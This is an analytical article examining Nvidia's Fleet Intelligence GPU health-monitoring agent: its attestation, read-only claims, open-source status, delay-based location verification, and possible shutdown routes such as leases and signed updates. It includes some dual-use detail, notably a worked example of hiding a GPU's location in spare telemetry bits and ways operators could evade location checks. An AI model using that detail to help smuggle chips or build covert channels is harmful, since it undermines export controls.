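5. The service checks that the certificates are genuine, that the signature matches and that the nonce is the one just issued. It then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware.
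6. The service returns a pass or a fail to Fleet Intelligence, and the customer sees the result on the dashboard.

Without the nonce, an intruder could record a good answer on Monday, install hostile firmware on Tuesday and send Monday's answer again. The nonce prevents this because the signature on Monday's answer covers Monday's nonce, so it fails the check against Tuesday's.

The check covers Blackwell GPUs and their successor, Vera Rubin. It does not cover Hopper GPUs, including the H20, the chip over which China summoned Nvidia. Gu and colleagues found that Hopper chips can produce signed reports in confidential computing mode, but Fleet Intelligence does not use these reports. Even on Blackwell, Nvidia limits the check to servers that are not in confidential computing mode.

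A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip produced the answer and that its measured firmware is what Nvidia issued. This helps a customer who fears that a reseller or an intruder has tampered with the GPU. The check also catches outdated firmware, which may be a more common problem than sabotage.

But a pass shows only that the firmware matches Nvidia's reference values, not that it is harmless. Nvidia both writes the firmware and publishes those values. If it put a shutdown function into an official release, the reference value for that release would reflect the function, and every affected GPU would pass.

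The check also has technical gaps. The measurements cover only particular pieces of firmware and configuration, so a pass is little evidence about anything else, including the agent and the operating system. An attacker who exploits a flaw in running firmware may also leave its measurements unchanged. NVIDIA renamed the result from `integrityCheck` to `verificationCheck` in version 1.9 of the service, according to the release notes in its *Fleet Intelligence*. The new name fits better, since "integrity" could suggest a wider guarantee than the comparison gives.

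Attestation could still help a customer who distrusts Nvidia, if the customer can keep the measurements as well as the pass-or-fail result. Operators in Germany, Brazil and China who run the same firmware version could then compare their hashes. A different hash in China would mean that the Chinese operator had received different firmware. Matching hashes would make a secret version for one country unlikely, but the comparison would not detect a hidden function that every customer received.

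### Is the agent read-only?

NVIDIA says the agent is "read-only" and "will not make modifications to host configuration". The documented functions fit this description fairly well. None of the documented commands changes a GPU's clock speed or power limit. The agent does write to its own database and save its own credentials, but it would be unreasonable to call that modifying the customer's system.

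This is how the program behaves now, but nothing in the operating system forces it to stay that way. Under NVIDIA's instructions, the agent runs with administrator rights, so a later version could change settings, delete files or restart the server.

The agent's origins are a reason to check that code. NVIDIA built it on GPUd, an open-source monitoring program from the cloud start-up Lepton AI, and now publishes GPUd under the name NVIDIA Lepton. Lepton AI's *GPUd* also states that the program "requires only read-only operations", but it adds that once an operator registers GPUd with the Lepton platform, the platform updates it automatically. Operators can prevent this by adding `--enable-auto-update=false` to a configuration file.

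GPUd's code includes functions for such updates. GPUd's *update* lists one, `UpdateExecutable`, that replaces the program's own file with a chosen version from a given address. Other functions update other packages and stop or restart system services. According to Lepton AI's *GPUd* (2026), the February 2026 version also had code for checking file signatures. As with GPU firmware, signature checks don't limit what the publisher can release, because the publisher holds the signing key.

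The code also defines messages that a server can send to GPUd, so communication can run both ways. In GPUd's *session* (2025), a request has fields for a method, a time range, a software version to update to and new configuration values. The reply has fields for the machine's health, events and metrics, which the machine itself holds, so the request must come from the server.

It is slightly less certain that GPUd can restart a machine on a remote request. GPUd's *reboot* (2025) contains a function that reboots the whole system and needs administrator rights. It has an optional delay, which the developers describe as useful for letting "the remote server" receive GPUd's response first. That comment makes little sense unless they expected a remote server to request the reboot. These published definitions do not quite prove it, because they do not include the code that would connect an incoming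 message to the reboot function. NVIDIA's *Node Operations* shows that DGX Cloud Lepton, the NVIDIA platform that uses GPUd, offers customers a reboot operation, but it does not state that GPUd carries it out.

Under the definitions used here, automatic updating alone makes registered GPUd a form of remote control. It is not a backdoor, because Lepton AI discloses the updating and the operator can turn it off. But GPUd shows that developers can sincerely describe a program as read-only, meaning that its monitoring only reads, even though an outside party can replace the program.

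NVIDIA appears to have left these functions out of Fleet Intelligence. The agent stores addresses for enrolment, metrics, logs and attestation challenges, but none for commands. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the administrator updates the agent by downloading and installing a new package. In the package list for version 1.2.1 of the agent, NVIDIA (2026) describes its own code for enrolment and exporting, and a "simplified" server for the local interface, but lists no package for remote sessions, reboots or automatic updates.

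That list doesn't settle what the agent can do, because the agent also imports code from GPUd. One listed package, for example, is a thin layer over GPUd's code for describing the machine. Like GPUd, the agent has an option to inject faults for testing. Nvidia leaves this option off by default and describes it as local, so it gives the company no remote access, but it shows that the agent's code can do more than take readings.

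The public documents suggest that GPUd's session, reboot and update packages were removed from the agent, but they leave open whether some of this code remains in the program without being used. Both programs are written in Go, so an inspector can quickly check whether the packages are still there. Running `go list -deps ./cmd/fleetint` in a copy of the agent's source code prints every package that goes into the finished program. If these packages are missing from the output, the program does not contain them. If any of them appear, the inspector would have to find out whether the agent ever uses them.

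### Is it open source?

Anyone can read, change and redistribute the agent's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence. But the agent depends on other software, and "open source" describes only some of it:

| Component | What it does | Licence or access |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence agent | Collects and exports readings | Apache 2.0 |
| GPUd | Supplies monitoring code to the agent | Apache 2.0 |
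| DCGM | Reads the GPUs | NVIDIA calls it open source, but the agent requires a package called `datacenter-gpu-manager-4-proprietary` |
| `nvattest` | Runs attestation | NVIDIA calls its Attestation SDK open source; its installation guide gives no licence for this package |
| `corelib` | Supplies evidence from the GPU to `nvattest` | The installation guide gives no licence |
| Driver | Connects the operating system to the GPU | Source code for the kernel part; other parts only as compiled files |
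| GPU firmware | Runs the chip | Compiled files, some of them encrypted |
| Fleet Intelligence service | Stores and analyses the data | Runs on Nvidia's servers, out of customers' reach |

The entry for DCGM looks contradictory, probably because Nvidia publishes most of DCGM's code but keeps certain modules closed. Either way, an operator who follows the standard instructions installs at least one package that Nvidia labels proprietary.

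The open agent is still useful because it controls which readings leave the server. An engineer can read the code that builds each message and check whether it includes a given field. If Nvidia had kept the agent closed too, customers would have had to infer its behaviour from encrypted traffic.

Reading the code only helps if the program on the server came from that code. Most customers will install the compiled package that Nvidia provides. Nvidia publishes a checksum for each download, which customers can use to detect a damaged file. The checksum gives much less protection against somebody who can replace both it and the file, and none against Nvidia. A cautious operator can instead read the source code and compile the agent from it.

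DCGM and the attestation tools come from Nvidia's software repository, which the administrator adds to the server at installation. The next general system upgrade can therefore install new versions of them, even if the operator has inspected the agent and left it unchanged. To keep the server as inspected, the operator has to lock the versions of all these packages.

An engineer also cannot tell from the agent's source code what happens to the data after it reaches Nvidia's servers. Nvidia could combine one customer's readings with another's, or pass them to a government, without changing the agent. Contracts and law may restrict this.

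### Is it opt-in?

Originally, someone with administrator rights had to install the service's agent and then enrol it with a token from the customer's own account. Without enrolment, an installed agent has no credentials for Nvidia's service. The operator can leave the service later, and Nvidia documents no penalty on the GPU for doing so.

After enrolment, nearly all the monitoring components are on by default, and the operator has to find and turn off the unwanted ones. NVIDIA also says the service will "continuously gather anonymous signals" about faults across its customers' machines to improve its predictions. The agent's configuration guide lists no separate switch for this, so a customer who enrols to get a dashboard appears to contribute to NVIDIA's failure research as well.

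Opting in may affect more than the person who does it. Nvidia offers the service to owners, operators and cloud tenants. If an operator enrols a server while a tenant is training a model on it, the activity readings will partly describe the tenant's work. A tenant with administrator rights on a rented server could also enrol it and send the owner's serial numbers to Nvidia. The enrolment command requires a valid token and administrator rights, but no one else's agreement.

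In December 2025, the service could fairly be called opt-in, at least for whoever controlled the server. It is no longer opt-in for the cloud companies outside the United States that Nvidia has required to use it since its November 2026 announcement.

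## Can health data reveal where a GPU is?

The cloud companies that must now run Fleet Intelligence are supposed to use it to show auditors where their chips are. Yet the agent's description of a machine has no field for coordinates, and a data-centre GPU has no satellite receiver. GPS would be of little use in any case, because it fails inside data centres, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The location has to come from one of four other sources:

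| Source | Does it need a location feature? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's declaration | Yes, but only a form to fill in | Whatever the operator enters |
| The network address | No, any internet connection reveals one | Usually the country, sometimes the city |
| The delay of a reply | Not to locate the machine that replies, but the chip must sign the reply if the result is to apply to the chip | A maximum distance |
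| Hidden encoding in other readings | Yes, and somebody has to build it deliberately | Anything the sender already knows |

### What the operator declares

The compute zone an administrator types in at enrolment is one such declaration. According to NVIDIA's *Grouping and Tagging*, customers can also edit a zone's GPS coordinates on the website and give a machine a free-form "location" tag. A server with no compute zone appears as "Unassigned".

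This is ordinary record-keeping for a company with servers in Frankfurt and São Paulo, but a smuggler would enter a permitted address. Since version 1.5 of the service, customers have been able to request an inventory report digitally signed by NVIDIA. If the report includes a compute zone, the signature does not prove that the zone is correct.

### What the network address gives away

A computer that sends a message over the internet has to include an address for the reply. Nvidia's servers therefore receive an address from every enrolled machine, even if the operator has turned off the field that reports it. Any other company whose monitoring service or software updates the operator uses also receives an address. Commercial databases match these addresses to countries more reliably than to cities.

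An operator can defeat this by sending the traffic through a relay in another country, because Nvidia then receives the relay's address. A multinational might innocently do the same by sending all its outgoing traffic through one gateway in Singapore, which makes its servers in Jakarta appear to be there.

Even without a tracking function, other fields can narrow down the location or contradict the address. In NVIDIA's list of fields, the example for a machine's last start is a time in July followed by "+02:00", which means two hours ahead of Universal Time. If the server is set to local time, that fits Germany or South Africa and rules out China and the United States. But administrators can choose any time zone, and many set all their servers to Universal Time. A server's name may also contain a city code.

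### How a delay limits the distance

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, or roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. A checker can use this to work out how far away a machine could be. The checker needs a landmark, meaning a server in a known place. The landmark sends a message, and measures the time until the reply arrives. The signal has to cover the distance twice in that time, so

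*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

where *d* is the distance to the machine, *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the round-trip time. If the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the machine is at most 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 km away.

The formula gives a maximum distance because real replies are slower than the ideal. Cables do not run in straight lines, routers hold messages in queues, and the machine needs time to respond. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the maximum. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which proposes a similar check for websites, cites a typical delay of about 5 milliseconds at the edge of the network. That delay alone would raise the maximum to 500 km for a server right next to the landmark.

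An operator can also delay replies on purpose. A 20-millisecond delay would raise the maximum possible distance by 2,000 km and could make the check useless. But the operator could not make a distant machine appear close, because the reply would have to arrive before a signal could complete the journey. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a fast reply is strong evidence that the machine is near, while a slow one proves very little.

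The figure of 200 km per millisecond assumes ordinary fibre. Radio links, and laser links between satellites, carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A checker who suspects a well-funded smuggler should use the higher speed, which raises the maximum distance for a 4-millisecond reply to 600 km.

This lack of precision is often acceptable for export control. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply in 2 milliseconds. The machine must be within 200 km of it, or 300 km at the higher speed. It could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia, but not in China. With several landmarks, there is a circle on the map around each one, and the machine must be where all the circles overlap.

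Some methods also estimate the most likely position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version that uses past measurements from each landmark to allow for congestion and indirect routes. It can give a smaller area when the operator is honest. But because it treats a long delay as a sign of distance, an operator could shift the estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others, a weakness the maximum distance does not have.

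*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* tested location checks on real GPUs. Its method used 167 landmarks from RIPE, Europe's internet registry, to place a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, within 270 km of its declared site, and it rejected all 11 decoys. It located a newer B200 to within 44 km. The paper recommends the method for cooperative hosts, so these results do not show how well it would work against a smuggler.

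### Why the chip itself has to sign the reply

The formula gives the maximum distance to whichever machine replied. A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to reply to the landmark while the GPU runs in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away.

To prevent this, the landmark can include a fresh random number in its message and require the GPU to sign that number, as in attestation. The computer in Singapore does not have the GPU's secret key, so it would have to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. The GPU could not prepare the signature in advance because the number is unpredictable.

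EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence combines its readings with communication delays to estimate where equipment is. Nvidia's release notes mention new delay measurements in version 1.5, but these cover the path that machine descriptions take to Nvidia's servers, and their stated purpose is performance monitoring and troubleshooting. Delays in ordinary traffic like this can help locate a server or its relay, but they don't establish where the GPU is.

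The agent's daily attestation check includes a random number and a signature from the chip, so Nvidia could in principle time the response to calculate the GPU's maximum distance. But a signal in fibre can travel to the farthest point on Earth, about 20,000 km away, and back in 200 milliseconds. If the agent and the GPU together take longer than that to produce the signed measurements, Nvidia couldn't rule out any location on Earth. A useful check would probably need a separate, much faster exchange with the chip.

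Nvidia could probably add a location check without redesigning the chip. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a former Intel firmware engineer named Petrie estimates that a firmware update would be enough and would take little work. The same article quotes Nvidia acknowledging that a system sending "limited telemetry", including location, would be technically feasible. The GPU would still depend on software in the server to relay its messages. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that location checks based on delay will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

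The scheme also depends on the key staying inside the GPU. Someone with physical access might extract it and install a copy in the computer in Singapore, which could then sign replies immediately. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes instead identifying each GPU by the physical quirks of its hardware. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, so it may do worse across the hundreds of thousands of similar chips a regulator would have to tell apart.

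### How delay checks compare with inspections

By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of ways to detect such smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (CSET and Tavenner, 2026) is an interview with Feldgoise about the results.

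The researchers compared five kinds of method:

- visits by inspectors
- inspections in which the owner mails in the chip
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which covers GPS, delay checks, and "topology" methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to

Of the methods assessed, only visits by inspectors and delay checks were judged verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others were not secure enough, and some were also not accurate or verifiable enough.

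Based on Nvidia's public documents, Fleet Intelligence looks most like an inventory management tool. It would be more like a delay check if Nvidia timed signed replies from the chips.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and visits never detected more diverted chips per dollar than delay checks did. This is plausible because each visit requires an inspector to travel, while another message costs almost nothing once the landmarks are running. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) puts the cost of a software-only system at less than $1 million, and AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Still, nobody knows how many chips smugglers divert or how hard they would work to fool the checks. The simulations can cover a wide range of guesses about both, but they cannot show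 which guesses are right.

The press has widely repeated an accuracy figure of "about 20 miles at best". Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) took it from Tech Times, which attributed it to CSET. The formula suggests this is a reasonable best case. Twenty miles is 32 km, which corresponds to a round trip of 0.32 milliseconds. A reply that fast would require a landmark in or near the same city and almost no delay in the network or the chip. The 44 km result for the B200 is close to this limit, but real measurements can be much worse, as with the 270 km result for the V100.

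A delay check accurate to 20 miles can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. It also can't show who is using a chip, as Voltgrid News points out. A Chinese company could rent GPUs in Malaysia over the internet without moving any of them from their permitted location. CSET's researchers recommend keeping physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. Nvidia says it will continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

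### How a location could hide in other readings

An operator who has studied the agent's list of fields might still worry that a temperature or power reading contains a secret message. A message identifying the square kilometre of the Earth's surface where the GPU is would need only 29 bits (binary digits). The surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, and a 29-bit number has 537 million possible values.

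The agent reports how much energy each GPU has used, in millijoules. A GPU drawing 700 watts uses 42 million millijoules a minute, so nobody reading the total needs the last digit. Hostile firmware could change the total by one when needed, making it even to send a 0 and odd to send a 1. A server with eight GPUs would send 8 bits a minute and could report its position to the nearest square kilometre in four minutes.

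Using more fields would make the channel much larger. NVIDIA lists dozens of measurements, most of them taken separately for each GPU, so a server with eight GPUs can easily send 200 numbers a minute. Some of these, such as a yes-or-no fault flag, have no digit to spare. But if 200 numbers each had one spare bit, the capacity would be

200 × 60 × 24 = 288,000 bits a day

That is enough for more than 9,900 positions. If the sender encrypted the bits first, they would look as random as the natural noise in the readings. An engineer who decrypted the agent's traffic could read every number without noticing anything wrong.

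The operator can remove much of this capacity by rounding the readings before they leave the server. Rounding the energy total to the nearest thousand joules would not hinder a technician looking for a failing GPU. The agent is open source, so an operator could compile a version that rounds the readings. Hostile firmware could still use the channel by altering larger digits or the timing of error reports, but it would have to make bigger and more noticeable changes.

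A GPU would also have to learn its location before it could hide it in health data. Its firmware would have to get a network address or some other clue from the server's software. The agent already openly sends Nvidia the server's public address, so a hidden copy would give Nvidia little new information about most customers. It would matter mainly if an operator had removed the address and sent the readings through a relay. The calculation shows that health data has room for a hidden location, but there is no public evidence that Nvidia has put one there.

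### When does a location check become tracking?

Location verification checks something narrow, such as whether a chip is in a country where its owner may use it. The result takes one bit to record, while a position to the nearest square kilometre on Earth takes 29 bits. Tracking means recording a chip's location over time to follow its movements.

A chip can pass a location check without revealing its exact location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure device to an AI chip. The device could contact a landmark and measure the delay, potentially without identifying itself. The regulator would receive the device's signed statement that it was in an allowed area, but not the delay measurement.

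US supporters of location checks describe a less private arrangement that still stops short of continuous tracking. Under the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's reading of the Chip Security Act, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. Agencies would get no real-time feed. As an example, the group describes checking that a chip is within a 50-mile (80 km) radius. The reply would have to arrive within about 0.8 milliseconds, which is realistic only with a landmark nearby.

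Repeating a check often and keeping the results can turn it into tracking without any change to the chip. Fleet Intelligence's health messages arrive every minute. If Nvidia stored the network address with each one, it could reconstruct where a server has connected from over the past year. That would be coarse tracking, even if auditors only ever used the latest entry.

Most of that record would show no change, because GPUs in a data centre rarely move. It would be useful when the address changes or the messages stop. The dashboard shows when each machine was "last seen", so a silence would be easy to notice. It would be hard to interpret, because someone might have stolen the server, its network card might have failed, or the operator might have unenrolled it.

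Nvidia did not say in its November announcement whether the US export-control agency will receive data outside its audits, according to Voltgrid News. The answer affects how much of the record would reach the US government, and an operator cannot learn it by inspecting the agent.

### Can Nvidia's denial and the reports both be true?

NVIDIA wrote in its announcement of the service that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". On the same page, it told customers they could view their GPUs by compute zone, and it confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate a chip's country. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* reported that NVIDIA could not use the software to switch off smuggled GPUs, but could probably use the data to work out how they had reached China.

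These statements are compatible because the denial is about the GPU and the reports are about the system around it. An enrolled H20 does not need to detect its own location, because the server's network address indicates the country, the agent adds the GPU's serial number, and the operator may have entered a compute zone. If the operator removes the agent, Nvidia no longer receives any of this information from it.

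Some reporting has blurred this distinction. Nvidia's November requirement is for a software agent, but the web-page title of Udinmwen's (2026) article about it, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, called the product "hardware-level location tracking".

Even so, Nvidia may be able to find out which country an enrolled GPU is in, which customers might not expect from the phrase "no hardware tracking". The phrase would become harder to defend if Nvidia began timing replies signed with a key inside the chip. Nvidia could fairly say it built the key for attestation, but the location check would then depend on the GPU's hardware.

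## Can a read-only channel still help to shut a GPU down?

A program that only takes readings cannot switch a GPU off, but its health data helps anyone who can do so by other means choose which GPUs to disable. Fleet Intelligence's agent reports each chip's serial number, its firmware version and the server's network address. These details would usually be enough to single out the GPUs of one company or one country.

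An outside party could disable a GPU in five main ways. Only the first two require anything new to reach the machine:

| Route | What has to go in | What has to come out | What a read-only agent could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | The command | Nothing | The target's serial number and address |
| Signed update that adds a shutdown function | The update | Nothing | A list of the machines that have installed it |
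| Lease that lapses | Nothing (a renewal would keep the GPU running) | Usually a request for renewal | The request, and reasons to grant or refuse it |
| Failed attestation | Only the usual random number | The chip's signed measurements | Everything the check needs |
| Withdrawal of drivers, patches or support | Nothing | Nothing | A record of who uses which chips and versions |

A direct shutdown command is the easiest method to block. It needs a working path into the machine and software that will obey it. Unlike GPUd, the Fleet Intelligence agent has no documented address for commands, so the order would have to come through another program or the management controller. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a way for governments to disable AI chips, but rejects commands as unreliable because a smuggler can hide a chip, shield it from radio signals and keep it off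 the internet.

A disk can carry an update even to a disconnected machine, but Nvidia must sign the update and somebody at the data centre must install it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes how a government could openly use this route to restrict chips that customers have already bought. Owners would have little reason to install such an update, so Petrie suggests requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier export approval for future purchases. Downgrade protection would then stop owners from reinstalling the older firmware.

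Reporting helps with this second route. Petrie wants owners to prove by attestation that they have installed the new firmware and that the chip will no longer accept the old version. Fleet Intelligence already collects firmware versions and runs a daily attestation check on Blackwell chips, so Nvidia could see much of this without changing the agent.

Failed attestation does not change the GPU. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a familiar example. Many multiplayer games now use a security chip in the player's computer to prevent cheating. A computer that fails the check still works, but the game can block it.

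In a data centre, a customer might keep its AI model encrypted and release the key only to a GPU that passes attestation. If Nvidia removed a firmware version from its list of reference values, every GPU running that version would fail, and the customer's own systems would refuse to use them. A read-only agent could carry all the data this requires, because the measurements are sent out and the refusal happens elsewhere. The damage would depend on how many systems required a pass. A company training its own model in its own building could ignore the result, and Nvidia documents no effect on the GPU when a Fleet Intelligence check fails.

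Withdrawing support takes the longest to cause harm. The GPU keeps running the software it has, but a new AI model may need a newer version of CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, and security flaws in the old driver stay unpatched. This is hardly a kill switch, because any supplier can stop supporting a customer. But refusing all updates, the obvious defence against a hostile one, leaves an operator in much the same position as losing support.

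### How a GPU can stop without receiving a command

With a lease, the GPU stops by default and needs fresh permission to keep running. Engineers call this a dead man's switch, after the handle on a train that applies the brakes if the driver lets go. In Petrie's firmware design, it works like this:

1. A regulator writes a small file, called a licence, containing the identity of one chip, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock). The regulator signs the file with its private key.
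2. The owner loads the licence. The chip's firmware checks the signature, the chip's identity and whether the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. The firmware records the number in permanent memory, so that nobody can use the same licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports this and refuses to compute.

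None of these steps includes an order to stop. The regulator can disable the GPU by doing nothing.

Petrie counts clock cycles because every AI chip can keep track of them and they correspond closely to running time. His sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A GPU running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in

10¹⁵ / (1.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 667,000 seconds

or 7.7 days. A 30-day lease for the same GPU would need about 3.9 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

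Suppose a GPU receives a 30-day lease at the start of day 1 and runs continuously. Later that day, the operator disconnects it from every network to test whether anyone outside can shut it down.

| Day | Lease remaining at the start of the day | What an observer sees | Messages received since the disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 days | The GPU runs at full speed | None |
| 29 | 2 days | The GPU runs at full speed | None |
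| 31 | None | The GPU halts or becomes extremely slow | None |

Cutting the connection is a good test of whether the GPU depends on it only if the operator keeps it cut for longer than the lease lasts. On day 2, the observer might reasonably conclude that the GPU doesn't depend on an outside connection, and that conclusion would still be wrong on day 29, after four weeks of evidence for it.

An operator who uses a firewall to block stop commands makes things worse, because the firewall also blocks the renewal, and without it the GPU shuts down.

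The design determines what the observer sees on day 31. A disclosed lease would probably give a warning first, and Petrie's chip reports that it has run out of licences. A hidden lease could produce an ordinary fault code, and the operator might replace the card. Some designs slow the chip instead of halting it. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its performance. A training run with ten days left would then need another 1,000 days.

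In some designs, a restart would reveal the lease before it expired. Petrie's firmware version loses the unused part of a licence when the power goes off. The disconnected GPU would therefore stop on day 2 if the operator restarted it that day and it had no spare licence in memory.

A chip can also depend on a lease without ever connecting to a network. For his "Offline Licensing" scheme, Petrie suggests that owners of isolated data centres could collect their chips' identity numbers and email them to the regulator from another computer. Somebody would then carry the licences into the data centre.

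A strictly read-only agent could send the request to renew the GPU's licence. A separate program could fetch the new licence and pass it to the GPU, since an agent that did this would no longer be read-only. The agent would matter more to the decision on whether to renew. If its health data showed a serial number at an address in the wrong country, the regulator could decline to renew, and the GPU would stop without the agent having changed anything on the machine.

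This requires a lease built into the GPU. Nvidia documents none for its data-centre chips, and without a lease or some other means of disabling the chip, the health data could not be used to shut it down.

### Performance limits that Nvidia has sold

Nvidia has previously restricted what customers can do with its GPUs. In early 2021, people were buying graphics cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for performing huge numbers of calculations called hashes. A week before the new RTX 3060 card went on sale, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced on Nvidia's blog that the card's driver would detect Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Miners could buy a separate product instead.

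The limit depended on more than the driver. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes an Nvidia spokesman describing a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, which was supposed to stop anyone from removing the limiter.

In March 2021, Nvidia admitted that a driver for developers had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that lifted the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limit in some configurations, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. A later driver, version 466.27, restored the limit.

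Miners also found their own ways around the limit, such as mining a second currency at the same time to use the rest of the card's capacity. After they found a complete bypass, Nvidia released another driver that closed it. That driver cut an RTX 3060 from 46 million hashes a second to 25 million. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Re-Enables LHR On Its Graphics Cards With New Driver* notes that owners could avoid this by installing the previous driver.

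In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. The following month, Nvidia dropped the limiter in driver 522.25. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that, in the magazine's own test, an RTX 3080 Ti went from 75 million hashes a second to more than 103 million with the new driver, on a currency that used nearly the same calculations as Ethereum mining had.

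Nvidia had announced the limiter before selling the card, and the security company Sophos said the slowdown was done on purpose "but not secretly". The limiter was also not a remote kill switch, because it responded to the program running on the card without any signal from Nvidia, and it did not slow games. Nvidia also said it was not slowing cards that people already owned, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia is 'not limiting the performance of GPUs already sold'*.

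Still, it meets part of the definition of a kill switch used here, because someone other than the operator had cut the GPU's performance at a particular task. It shows that Nvidia can build a restriction into the chip, firmware and driver together, and can later change what a sold card does by releasing a new driver. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that the release notes for driver 522.25 did not mention the removal. This change helped owners, but those who relied on the release notes would also have missed a harmful change that was left out of them.

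Nvidia's virtual-GPU software comes closer to a lease. It lets several virtual machines share one card, and each borrows a licence for a limited time from a licence server. Without a licence, a virtual machine starts at full capability and then gradually loses performance. Nvidia discloses this in its licensing documentation. Customers can run the licence server on their own network, so the slowdown doesn't require a message from Nvidia either. The slowdown affects only the virtual GPU, and the operator can still use the card without the sharing software.

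Intel has applied a similar idea to the processor itself. Its On Demand programme requires customers to buy licences to use certain functions already in the chip, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Buyers accept such arrangements when they know the terms. In 2025, the Chinese government was concerned that the H20 might contain a restriction that no buyer had agreed to.

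### How Chinese state media said a shutdown could work

On 10 August 2025, ten days after the summons, the social media account Yuyuan Tantian published an article calling the H20 unsafe. The account is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025). The article gave far more technical detail than the regulator had.

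Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes three ways to build a remote shutdown, here in a machine translation:

- A hidden circuit in the H20's power management module could cut the power or push the voltage to an unstable level. It could act after a set running time, or at a certain temperature or voltage. The article's example is a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use.
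- Altered start-up firmware could check the chip's location or authorisation each time it starts, and then block it or reduce its performance.
- An update to CUDA or the driver could deliver an instruction that activates a hidden function.

All three are technically plausible. The second resembles Petrie's proposal, and the third is a signed update. A company that designs the chip and its power controls could add the first, and an expert from the Chinese security company Qianxin told Yuyuan Tantian that doing so during production would be relatively easy, though expensive. The article also makes a fair point about motive and opportunity. Nvidia sold the H20 almost exclusively in China, so a shutdown function in that model would cause little damage elsewhere.

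But the article contains no evidence that anyone had found such a function, such as a test on an H20, a photograph of a suspicious circuit or a passage of firmware. A GPU running continuously reaches the example's 500-hour limit in 21 days. Chinese customers had bought H20s before the American block in April 2025, so by August many of those chips would have passed the limit, and a mass shutdown would have been hard to miss. This rules out only a 500-hour timer on chips in heavy use. There could still be a longer timer or a different trigger.

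Yuyuan Tantian relied mainly on the CNAS report for evidence of American intentions. It correctly reported that CNAS wanted chips to need a periodically renewed licence, and that many of the necessary security features were already common in chips from Nvidia and others. It also correctly reported the idea of rewarding cooperative companies with easier access to foreign markets, including lower-risk customers in China. It used this to suggest that Washington's decision to allow H20 sales again was suspicious.

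The article left out the parts of the CNAS report that weaken its own case. CNAS wrote that its proposals did not require secret monitoring or "insecure 'back doors'". It also found that current chips had some but not all of the necessary components, and that existing security features needed strengthening before anyone could rely on them against a determined owner. It estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to do this.

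If a company had started work when the report came out in January 2024, it would have needed until July 2025 even by the shortest of those estimates. The H20 was on sale before then, so its silicon is very unlikely to contain the hardened mechanism that CNAS proposed.

The think tank CNAS suggested that, in the short term, companies could send exported chips firmware updates with an early form of operating licence, especially where the risk of smuggling was high. A Chinese official could reasonably find this alarming, but it was a recommendation for the future and is not evidence that Nvidia carried it out.

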